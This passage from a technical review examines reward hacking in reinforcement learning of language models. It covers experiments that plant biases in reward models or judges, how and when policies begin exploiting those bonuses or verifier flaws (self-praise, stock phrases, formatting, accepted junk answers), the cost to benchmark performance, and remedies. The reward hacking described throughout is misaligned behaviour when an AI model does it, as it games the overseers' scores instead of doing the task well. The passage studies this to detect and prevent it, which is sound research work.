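Other researchers treat a strong judge as the best available evidence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains the policy on one judge's reward and grades the results with a stronger judge from a different model family. The paper notes that the stronger judge "is not ground truth", but the policy doesn't train on that judge's grades. CHERRL's clean score, by contrast, is part of the training reward, so training can exploit the clean judge's errors as well as the planted bonus.

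Probe pairs establish the least. They can reveal a bias without an estimate of how good either response is, but without that estimate they can't show whether a policy became better or worse during training. Researchers also have to decide what the right preference is. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the beginning of answers, they chose the reasonable standard that the hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of an incorrect one.

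### What the clean score contains

Wang and colleagues describe an ordinary judge's score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases and random noise. The same description applies to their clean judge:

clean score = true reward + natural biases + noise

proxy reward = true reward + natural biases + noise + α × flag

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves exactly the planted part. But you can't tell from the clean score alone how much of it is true reward. Wang and colleagues label the clean score "unbiased" in their formulas, and they explain that they mean only that it contains no planted bonus.

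The clean judge may already raise or lower scores for the planted feature. Self-praise, for example, has appeared in earlier training runs with rubric judges even though nobody planted it. If the clean judge adds 0.1 for self-praise and the planted bonus is 0.5, the policy gains 0.6. The clean score then rises by 0.1 even though the response is no better, which hides some of the harm. If the judge instead lowers the score for self-praise, the total incentive is smaller than 0.5. Experimenters could measure this effect before training by having the clean judge score pairs of responses with and without the feature.

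*Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't create or remove a divergence during training. But natural biases often aren't fixed, because they depend on features that the policy can change. Suppose the clean judge overrates long answers by 0.1, and the policy switches from short answers to long ones while true quality falls by 0.05. The clean score then rises by 0.05, so the answers appear to improve although they got worse.

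The comparison policy trains on the clean score alone as its proxy reward, so it too can exploit that score's natural biases, which are the only errors available to it. If the policy trained with the planted bonus ends with a lower clean score, part of the gap may be real harm from the bonus, and part may come from the comparison policy exploiting the clean judge more successfully. Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on outside benchmarks, which measure lost ability more independently.

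No one has measured all the natural biases of CHERRL's clean judge, but studies of similar judges suggest what to look for. The policy and both judges belong to the Qwen family, and judges often favour their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines cases in which a model had failed a constraint that code could check. Qwen3-235B wrongly passed its own responses 1.3 times as often as those of unrelated models. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the ratio was 1.05, too close to 1 to be clear evidence of bias. On HealthBench, which has no exact answers, the reference was a majority vote of five judges, and the ratios were 1.12 and 1.06 respectively.

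These figures concern models judging their own responses, while CHERRL's judge grades a smaller model from its own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured bias toward whole families and found that, on medical questions, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. A rubric hardly reduced judges' preference for answers from exactly the same model, which was 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without. A steady preference like this would mostly shift CHERRL's clean score by a constant, but it could distort the trend if training made the policy's style more or less like the judge's.

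Length is another possible source of error. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B preferred the longer of two responses slightly more often than people did, by 3.3 percentage points in English and 2.2 on average across seven languages. Training could amplify this small effect. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), combining several judges reduces errors peculiar to one of them, but policies still inherit the biases that the judges share.

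### When the rubric itself is wrong

A judge could apply every criterion perfectly and still give a misleading score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a judge that agreed with stronger judges on about 92% of individual criteria. Three of those stronger judges then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

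The judges' more detailed grades help explain the reversal. On a seven-point scale, the trained model improved by about one point in completeness, but lost nearly three points in conciseness and about one each in factual accuracy and relevance. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to correctness or avoiding undesirable content. The judges who worked without a rubric were also language models, so their verdict isn't conclusive. But the same kind of judge reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric, so at least one of those conclusions must be a poor guide to overall quality.

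HealthBench is less lopsided, but Mahmoud and colleagues still found that 76% of its weight rewarded answers for including something. In CHERRL, the clean score on HealthBench could therefore rise because answers include more of the listed items, even if they are no better overall.

Some HealthBench rubrics also contain plain mistakes. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found several while adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. One criterion deducted 8 points for a desirable first-aid instruction. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. A judge that applied the rubrics perfectly would reproduce these errors. Over a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics, not from translation or differences between countries, although this doesn't show what share of all the criteria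 is faulty.

### How far people have checked the clean score

Wang and colleagues compared the clean score with human grades at 24 randomly chosen steps from different training runs. Two of them split the grading and used the same rubrics and guidelines as the judge. Their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is fairly close agreement. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found an average difference of 0.144 between their best automatic grader and a reference that physicians had agreed on, while individual physicians differed from each other by 0.235. The comparison is rough because the CHERRL check also covered instruction-following tasks, where many constraints leave less room for disagreement.

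But an average absolute difference doesn't show whether the judge's scores were too high or too low. If the errors are random and normally distributed, the average score over 100 responses would typically be off by only about 0.012. Systematic errors could create a large false trend. If the judge underrates every response by 0.095 early in training and overrates every response by 0.095 later, the average absolute difference is still 0.095, but the clean score rises by 0.19 with no change in quality.

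Knowing whether the judge graded above or below the humans, before and after the onset, would be more informative. If the judge's grades moved above the human ones as the policy adopted the planted feature, the clean score would understate the harm. Grades from people working without the rubric would also be useful. Wang and colleagues' graders followed the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the rubrics much as a person would, but not that the rubrics captured everything that matters.

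The check still rules out a judge that gives nearly random scores or badly misreads the criteria, since such a judge would not have come so close to the human grades. Large falls in the clean score are therefore probably real falls in rubric performance. Small changes, and claims about quality that the rubric doesn't cover, are much less certain.

### Adding a bonus or teaching a bias

Adding a bonus directly to the reward score lets experimenters set its exact size and compute any response's score with and without it. If they planted the bias in the training data instead, they would have to train a second reward model on unaltered data to get a comparable score without the bias. The two models might differ for reasons unrelated to the bias, such as the order of their training examples.

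The exact bonus is also simpler than a bias that a model has learned. CHERRL adds the same amount to the score whether a response uses "empower" once or twenty times, whatever the prompt and however good the rest of the response is. A learned bias may grow with repetition, spread to similar features or depend on the context, as may have happened with the preference for bold text that Zhang and colleagues planted. Natural biases may be just as irregular, since they also come from training.

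The two methods also put the bias in different places. A bias planted through data becomes part of the reward model's weights, where researchers can try to find or remove it. Fein and colleagues, for example, reduced several natural biases by removing particular directions from reward models' internal activations. That technique could not remove the planted bias from CHERRL's clean judge, because the bonus comes from a separate judge and is added to the clean judge's score afterward.

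With either method, experimenters may know the true reward well or poorly. The Sudoku experiments combined a learned bias with an exact checker, so the experimenters knew the harm but were uncertain how large the bias was. Egashira and colleagues knew both the planted error and the true reward exactly, though only for arithmetic. CHERRL covers medical advice and open-ended instructions, where planted biases are more like the ones developers worry about, but the true reward is much harder to measure.

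## When does a policy find and exploit a planted bias?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted feature only after the policy has produced it. When exploitation begins therefore depends heavily on how often the policy already uses the feature, while the bonus and the drift penalty determine how far exploitation could go. In CHERRL, exploitation began at step 68 in the fastest run and never began in two other runs.

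### Where training would end

With a drift penalty β, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(score/β). Suppose every response with a certain feature earns a bonus α, and the feature is unrelated to quality. The clean score then has the same effect on responses with and without the feature, so it cancels out and only the bonus matters:

new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(α / β)

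Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same rule for the odds between two individual responses. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^5, or about 148.

| Share with the feature before training | Share under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |

The same bonus can make a feature dominate a policy's responses or barely change them, depending on how common the feature is at the start. The rarest feature in the table would need a bonus of 0.92 to reach half of all responses.

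If responses with the feature tend to be lower in quality, the bonus has to outweigh that loss. If they are worse by 0.3, for example, their net advantage is 0.2, the multiplier falls to 7.4, and a feature that starts at 2% ends at 13%. If they are worse by more than 0.5, the feature becomes rarer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that a feature becomes more common when the average of e^(score/β) is higher among responses that have it than among the rest. The exponential gives the most weight to the top-scoring responses, so a feature can spread even if it lowers the average score. Suppose all responses without the feature score 0.6, while 90% of those with it score 0.4 and 10% score 1.0. Responses with the feature average only 0.46. With β = 1 the feature becomes slightly rarer, but with β = 0.1 its odds rise more than fivefold. A bias could therefore look harmless in a trial run with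 a strong drift penalty (high β) but spread under a weaker one.

Best-of-N selection has a simpler end point. If the bonus outweighs every difference in quality, a response with the feature wins whenever the N candidates include one. For a feature that appears in a share p of responses, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the bonus is large enough that best-of-N always picks a response with the planted feature when the sample contains one. If 5% of responses have the feature, the selected response will have it 56% of the time when N is 16. If only 0.01% have it, that rate falls to 0.16%, and N would have to be about 6,900 to give the feature an even chance of being selected. Raising the bonus further doesn't change these rates, because best-of-N uses only the ranking.

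*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also tests whether score differences predict the direction of change. The prompts contained a user's false belief, and public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose agreement more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the others. These biases were natural, but the same reasoning applies to planted ones.

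### Why a rare feature takes so long

The formulas describe a perfectly optimised policy and ignore how long training takes to reach it. They apply the bonus to every possible response, whereas an algorithm such as GRPO can reward only the responses that the policy has sampled. Suppose each training step uses 32 prompts with eight responses each. A feature that appears in 2% of responses turns up about five times per step. One that appears in 0.01% turns up about once in 39 steps, and until it does, a bonus of any size has no effect.

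*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested how much this matters by planting habits in the policy, rather than a bias in the reward, and leaving the judges' natural flaws alone. The judges compared answers to maths problems with a reference answer, and some judges accepted a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported claim that the answer was correct. The team measured how often each of 14 such patterns fooled each judge. They then took a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's own correct answers, replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern, and fine-tuned the policy on the result.

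Before reinforcement learning began, they calculated each pattern's "exposure", the number of times per step that the judge should reward it:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern that took hold first was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often in only two. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. By the time a pattern took hold, the judge had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times.

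Six further runs separated the two factors by starting with just two planted patterns, one that was more common and one that the judge accepted more often. In four runs the more common pattern won, even though the judge accepted it less often (for example, 61% of the time against 90%). In the other two, the less common pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often. Lyu and colleagues had recorded their predictions in advance, and all six were correct.

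Without the planted habits, only 19 of about 175,000 responses contained one of the patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common in the main runs, and three runs without planted habits showed no exploitation in 300 steps. These results don't show that the judges are safe, since a longer run or a different policy might still find their flaws.

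Lyu and colleagues also built one judge with a planted flaw that made it accept any answer without the usual box around the final result. Exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses, which is within the range for the natural flaws.

The number of rewards is only part of the explanation. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so a rewarded exploit gets the largest advantage when honest attempts fail. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a rewarded response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one rewarded, but only 1 if half the group is rewarded.

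This may be why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, those that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, which was hard in one run and easy in the other. In seven pairs, a pattern took hold only in the run on hard problems, and in no pair did one take hold only in the run on easy problems. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. In CATCH, a coding environment with deliberate loopholes that Lyu and colleagues cite, the policy's starting habits and the difficulty of earning rewards also affected when hacking emerged.

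The first exploit doesn't always last. In three of the four runs where the more common pattern took over first, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses in each group use the same exploit, it no longer raises a response above the group's average, and only something that the judge accepts more often can spread. For the same reason, a policy that has fully adopted a planted feature might move on to a natural flaw that raises its score further.

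Exploitation can spread quickly when it is already common. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a fine-tuned policy exploited its verifier in 56.2% of test responses before GRPO. Twenty rounds of GRPO, with only 320 responses in total, raised that share to 97.8%, while correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### When exploitation began in CHERRL

In CHERRL, the second judge rewards every response in which it detects the feature, so the policy's starting habits should account for much of the difference in timing. Wang and colleagues emphasise a different factor, which they call entanglement: how strongly the feature goes together with success at the task. They measure it with an odds ratio:

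odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful responses / odds of the feature among the rest

A response counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. For example, if 5% of unsuccessful responses contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means about 2.7% of successful ones do. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 training steps, before any onset.

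Six of their eight settings led to reward hacking.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not reported | none |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
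| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| HealthBench | Format | not reported | none |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning makes a feature more common when it accompanies good answers, which helps the policy discover the bonus, and discourages the feature when it accompanies poor ones.

The evidence for this is thin. Across all six runs the order is imperfect, because the run with the highest odds ratio had only the third-earliest onset. Within each dataset, the three runs do follow the predicted order. Three runs can come in six orders, so both datasets would match by chance one time in 36. That is suggestive, but there was only one main run per setting, and self-praise came last in both datasets, so both matches may reflect the same fact about self-praise.

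The ratios also look too close to 1 to explain such long delays through the reward alone. Suppose 40% of responses without self-praise succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 26% of responses with self-praise would succeed. If a successful response scores 0.5 higher than an unsuccessful one, self-praise lowers the score by 0.07 points on average. Subtracting 0.07 from a bonus of 0.5 would hardly make the policy take four times as long to exploit self-praise as to exploit the lexical bias.

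Starting frequency is a plausible alternative explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute the two failures to rarity, because a blessing is unusual in a reply to a precise instruction and a rigid three-part structure is unusual in medical advice. They don't tabulate how often each feature appeared before training, so readers can't separate the effect of rarity from that of entanglement. Experimenters could separate them by first fine-tuning the policy to use each feature equally often, much as Lyu and colleagues controlled their patterns.

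### Difficulty and the size of the bonus

After onset, the prevalence of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in most of the policies. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct. To test whether the required structure was hard to produce, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the lexical feature every time, tone 98.67% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

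This explanation fits the slow growth of the format bias, although the evidence is one unusual bias in one dataset. The explanation doesn't account for when exploitation began. The policy could praise itself almost every time it was asked, yet self-praise was the last bias it began to exploit in both datasets. A model's ability to produce something on request poorly predicts how often it will do so unprompted.

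Wang and colleagues then repeated two of the runs with smaller and larger bonuses. The last two columns of the table below show when the feature reached a lower and a higher share of high-scoring responses. The higher share is 60% for the lexical bias and 30% for the format bias.

| Setting | Bonus α | Odds ratio | Onset | Step at 20% | Step at higher milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 139 | 168 |
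| HealthBench lexical | 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 93 | 111 |
| HealthBench lexical | 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| VerInstruct format | 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 171 | 311 |
| VerInstruct format | 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 171 | 311 |
| VerInstruct format | 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 169 | 312 |

A larger bonus clearly sped up the policy's uptake of the lexical bias, but its effect on the format bias is doubtful. The format bias's onset came 54 steps earlier, but the feature spread at almost exactly the same pace. Much of the earlier onset could come from the onset rule, because a larger bonus produces the required gap at a lower prevalence of the feature.

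GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group may be one reason more than tripling the bonus changed so little. The policy's limited ability to produce the format may be another.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lower odds ratios go with later onsets at every bonus size. Their figures support this only at α = 0.5. At 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias had the higher odds ratio and still started much later. When they calculated the ratios from the first 30 steps instead of 60, the format bias had the higher ratio at all three sizes. The comparison doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't disprove it either, because it mixes two datasets.

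### What the exploitation cost

Wang and colleagues gave the trained policies outside tests to measure lost ability. IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and HealthBench measures medical skills, which training on HealthBench was meant to improve. Arena-Hard and WritingBench cover more general tasks.

| Training | IFBench or HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
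| Before training | 31.7 (IFBench), 42.8 (HealthBench) | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct, no planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct, format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| HealthBench, no planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

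Every exploited bias lowered the score on the relevant skill compared with training without it. Self-praise lowered it the most in both datasets, even though it started late. The policies with the lexical and tone biases still scored slightly higher on HealthBench than before training, but they lost much of the improvement seen in training without the bias.

Arena-Hard scores barely reflected these losses. Three of the six exploiting policies scored higher on it than the corresponding policy trained without a planted bias. The VerInstruct policy with self-praise had the lowest IFBench score and the highest Arena-Hard score of its group. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge is biased toward some of the same features that the planted bonuses rewarded. If so, damage from a planted bias can fail to show up on a test that shares the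 bias. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, since each row comes from a single trained policy.

### Earlier evidence on training methods

In a 2024 study of format bias, Zhang and colleagues had already found evidence that the training method affects how strongly a policy exploits a learned bias. They used reward models with planted preferences for bold text and lists, and a baseline trained without the formatted responses.

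Their first policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It generated five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst of each five to form a preference pair. The team then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. This method is "offline" because the policy generated all its responses before training began.

All four reward models, including the baseline with no planted bias, made bold text and lists more common. The planted biases added to the effect. The reward model trained with extra bold pairs, for instance, produced the larger shift toward bold text. Experimenters need a comparison run because, as the baseline shows, a policy may adopt the planted feature for other reasons. Responses with lists may also be longer or better organised, and a reward model can favour those qualities without having seen a list in training.

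Best-of-N selection had a milder effect. With both biases planted, the share of selected responses containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If bold text had outweighed everything else and appeared independently in each response, choosing between two candidates would have raised 42.8% to 67%. The learned bonus was probably too small to outweigh most differences in quality. For some prompts, the policy may also have used bold text in all its responses or in none, in which case selection could not change how often it appeared.

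To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. They trained it against the reward model with both planted biases, using about 60,000 prompts for each method. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once. Iterative DPO split them into three rounds, and the updated policy generated new responses for each round. PPO generated and scored responses throughout training.

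| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The odds of bold text rose about 12-fold with offline DPO, 79-fold with PPO and 99-fold with iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. An offline method can learn only from the few bold responses in a fixed dataset, whereas an online method generates more of them as it trains and then rewards those too. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had produced about as much bias as offline DPO did with all 60,000, which suggests that fresh responses mattered more than extra data.

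The drift penalty may account for part of the gap. The team reset the reference policy after every round of iterative DPO, so the penalty restarted from a policy that had already drifted. In the ideal case, three rounds with a penalty of β allow as much drift as one round with β/3. PPO also started with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. These coefficients aren't directly comparable across the two algorithms, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of online sampling from the effect of weaker control over drift.

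The reward model preferred bold text and lists about equally often in probe pairs, but the odds of lists rose much less than the odds of bold text, only 3.4-fold even with iterative DPO. A preference rate in probe pairs evidently doesn't predict how much a policy will change, perhaps because it doesn't measure the size of the bonus or because many prompts have no natural use for a list.

It is also unclear how much the policies got worse. Their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose as they used more formatting. But GPT-4 judged the responses, and Zhang and colleagues had found that it strongly prefers bold text and lists. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, where format should matter less, scores rose from 76.9 to 80.5 with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6 with PPO.

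The team also evaluated a policy that other researchers had trained with iterative DPO from the same starting model, using a reward model with no planted bias. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, more than any of the policies trained on the planted bias. The comparison isn't controlled, because its reward model had learned from more preference data, but natural biases were strong enough to produce the same heavy use of bold text.

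### Drift penalties and larger models

Recent experiments on the drift penalty mostly concern natural errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests several penalty strengths on a 1-billion-parameter policy, with a gold reward model standing in for the true reward. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but also limited useful exploration. Lyu and colleagues used no drift penalty in their main runs, so their thresholds may not carry over to training that uses one.

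The findings on model size conflict. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge of medical answers. For each policy, they used stronger judges to check the criteria that the weak judge had newly begun to mark as met. The share that the stronger judges rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. The larger policies gave better answers overall, but exploitation grew at a similar rate across sizes.

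*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking in a coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, at a rate of 0.48 for 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for 14 billion. By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that among models that answer questions about images, larger ones hacked less, although a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked 11.9% of the time under the most favourable conditions.

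These results may differ because larger models are better at both exploiting the reward and solving the task. A larger model can write exploits that a smaller one can't, which should matter most when the exploit requires skill, as it often does in coding. It also solves more problems without exploits, so an exploit is less often the only rewarded response in its group. When a planted bias rewards something as easy as a stock phrase, extra skill would help little with the exploit, and a larger model might even adopt the phrase more slowly.

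## What does it show when a remedy removes a planted bias?

If a policy stops exploiting a planted phrase after researchers repair its reward model, the repair has probably weakened the reward model's preference for that phrase. But the policy's answers may be no better, and it may have started to exploit a different flaw. In two tests from 2024 and 2025, researchers measured how often a planted phrase appeared but didn't check whether the policy had started exploiting other features instead.

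### A penalty for treating the phrase differently

*Beyond Reward Hacking* aims for a reward that stays the same when only an irrelevant feature of a response changes. Enforcing this directly would require a second version of every response, identical except for that feature. Such pairs are easy to make when the feature is a prefix but hard when it is length, because cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words also changes what it covers. The paper therefore enforces a weaker condition, that rewards should have the same distribution among responses with the feature as among those without it.

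The reward model is trained to minimise

usual preference loss + weight × distance between the two distributions

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the averages of many functions of the reward in the two groups and takes the largest difference. MMD can therefore detect a phrase that makes rewards more extreme in both directions, even if the average reward stays the same. For length, the team sorted responses into 10 to 30 bins and added up the distances between all pairs of bins.

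They tried two versions of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all responses that have the feature with all those that don't. The conditional version makes the comparison separately for chosen and rejected responses.

The choice between the unconditional and conditional penalties matters when a feature correlates with quality. Suppose exactly one response in each pair has the phrase, and it is the chosen one in 80% of pairs. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the phrase might give every chosen response 1 point and every rejected one 0. Responses with the phrase would then average 0.8 points and the others 0.2. The unconditional penalty would penalize this gap even though the phrase didn't cause it. The conditional penalty would have no gap to penalize, because scores don't vary among the chosen responses or among the rejected ones.

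### "Yes, you are right."

To test the remedy, the team added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20%. If exactly one response in each pair has the phrase, the best-fitting bonus for it is about 1.39 points. The team fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses and added general dialogue data because the planted dataset had only 1,727 examples. They then trained the reward models and used PPO to optimise a policy against each.

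For each test prompt, the team sampled 50 responses and checked whether all 50 contained the phrase. The results are averages over three PPO runs.

| Reward model | Prompts on which all 50 responses had the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

Both penalties reduced the policy's reliance on the phrase, but the table doesn't show how common the phrase remained, which would require the share of all responses containing it. The table counts a prompt only if every sampled response contains the phrase. If all prompts were alike and the samples independent, a policy that used the phrase in 96.8% of its responses would produce the 19.78% in the last row, and the ordinary reward model's 92.67% would correspond to 99.85% of responses. The conditional policy might instead always use the phrase on a fifth of the prompts and never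 on the rest.

A small remaining preference could also have a large effect because the drift penalty was weak, with an initial coefficient of 0.01. If a remedy removed 95% of a 1.39-point bonus, the remaining 0.07 points would still multiply the phrase's odds by about 1,000 under the best possible policy, though PPO normally stops well short of that policy.

The prompts limit what the test can show about sycophancy. In each one, the user suggested the correct answer and added that they weren't sure, so "Yes, you are right." was a true statement. The team had planted a preference for that phrase, not for agreeing with falsehoods. Whether a policy uses the phrase therefore doesn't show whether it would agree with a user who was wrong.

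Fine-tuning had also taught the policy to use the phrase before reinforcement learning began. The paper acknowledges that this made the phrase a default pattern, but the table has no row for the fine-tuned policy. A reward model with no preference should leave the phrase about as common as it was after fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuned policy used the phrase in 80% of its responses, regardless of the prompt. It would almost never produce the phrase 50 times out of 50, so a result of 19.78% would mean that the repaired reward model still rewarded the phrase. If the fine-tuned policy already used the phrase almost every time, the same result might mean that the repaired model penalised it.

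The paper does include this baseline in a test of natural demographic bias. The average discrimination score was 0.171 before reinforcement learning, 0.121 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 0.058 after training with the unconditional penalty. Training with the ordinary reward model therefore lowered the score, but without the first figure a reader might think it had created the bias.

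Later tests fill some of these gaps. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) plants the same phrase in 40% of a preference dataset, placing it in the chosen response 70% of the time. It then tests directly whether flattery can outweigh quality, by checking whether the reward model still scores the better response higher when the worse one has the phrase. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) compares repaired reward models with one trained on the same data before the phrase was planted. That model provides a target for the repair, which is rarely available for natural biases.

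### When less bias comes with less accuracy

*Beyond Reward Hacking* also planted false links between topics and opinions. The team filtered datasets of business, film and shoe reviews so that all the positive reviews in each dataset involved one concept, such as food. The policy had to label each review as positive or negative. The bias score measures how much a concept's presence pushes the policy toward one label, with zero meaning no effect.

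The table averages the results for the three concepts tested in each dataset. The average bias ignores whether the push was toward "positive" or "negative".

| Reviews | Reward model | Average bias | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Yelp) | Ordinary | 13.9 | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| | Unconditional | 3.8 | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| | Conditional | 0.6 | 98.6% | 98.1% |
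| Films (IMDB) | Ordinary | 18.2 | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| | Unconditional | 11.7 | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| | Conditional | 6.2 | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| Shoes (Amazon) | Ordinary | 9.9 | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| | Unconditional | 2.3 | 65.3% | 58.3% |
| | Conditional | 1.8 | 82.4% | 84.2% |

The conditional penalty produced the lowest average bias on all three datasets. On business reviews, it also raised accuracy to about 98%. But on film reviews, accuracy fell by 16 points when the concept was present and 14 points when it was absent. For reviews that didn't mention acting, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 54.8%.

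A model that guessed at random between the two labels would have no bias and about 50% accuracy. Part of the conditional penalty's apparent success on film reviews may therefore come from the policy becoming worse at classifying reviews of any kind. The unconditional penalty removed less of the bias but improved accuracy by about 14 points, which makes it the better remedy for that dataset.

The ordinary reward model is also a doubtful baseline. The policy trained with it correctly labelled only 38.3% of shoe reviews that didn't mention style, which is worse than guessing. Without results from before reinforcement learning, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the planted bias and how much from an unsuccessful training run.

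The team's results on length, a natural bias, are less clear-cut. They trained 60 policies with different versions of the MMD penalty. They trained another 56 with an ordinary reward model and various settings, including explicit length penalties. They then compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. At similar lengths, the best policies trained with the MMD penalty tended to win more often, and stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter responses higher.

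But the two groups of runs varied different settings, and the evidence is mainly smoothed curves and the best runs from each group. The correct amount of length preference is also unknown, because some longer answers are better for the useful information they add, whereas the planted phrase adds nothing to an answer's quality.

### Mixing in answers to other questions

An earlier remedy doesn't require anyone to name the biased feature. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added responses from other prompts to the reward model's training data. They labeled any response written for the prompt, even one that annotators had originally rejected, as better than a response written for a different prompt. They labeled two responses written for other prompts as a tie.

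The off-topic responses keep their length, formatting and stock phrases, but they lose to on-topic responses or tie with each other. This gives the reward model evidence that those features don't make a response good. Each original pair can generate 14 new pairs. An on-topic response wins in eight of them, and the other six are ties.

To test a planted bias, Liu and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of chosen responses. If no rejected response has the prefix, the original data put no upper limit on the best-fitting reward bonus for it.

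The ties alone would change that. Of every 100 original pairs, about 10 have the prefix only on the winning response. The 600 corresponding ties include about 58 with the prefix on only one response. If a tie counts as half a win, responses with the prefix win 39 of 68 comparisons, or 57%, and the best-fitting bonus falls to 0.30. This calculation assumes that the prefix adds the same amount in every pair. Liu and colleagues used a model that reads the prompt and both responses together, so in principle it could learn to favour the prefix only when both responses are on topic.

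They scored a random half of the new pairs with the ordinary reward model and kept only those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. For ties, this resembles the selection by score gap that Moya and colleagues later tested.

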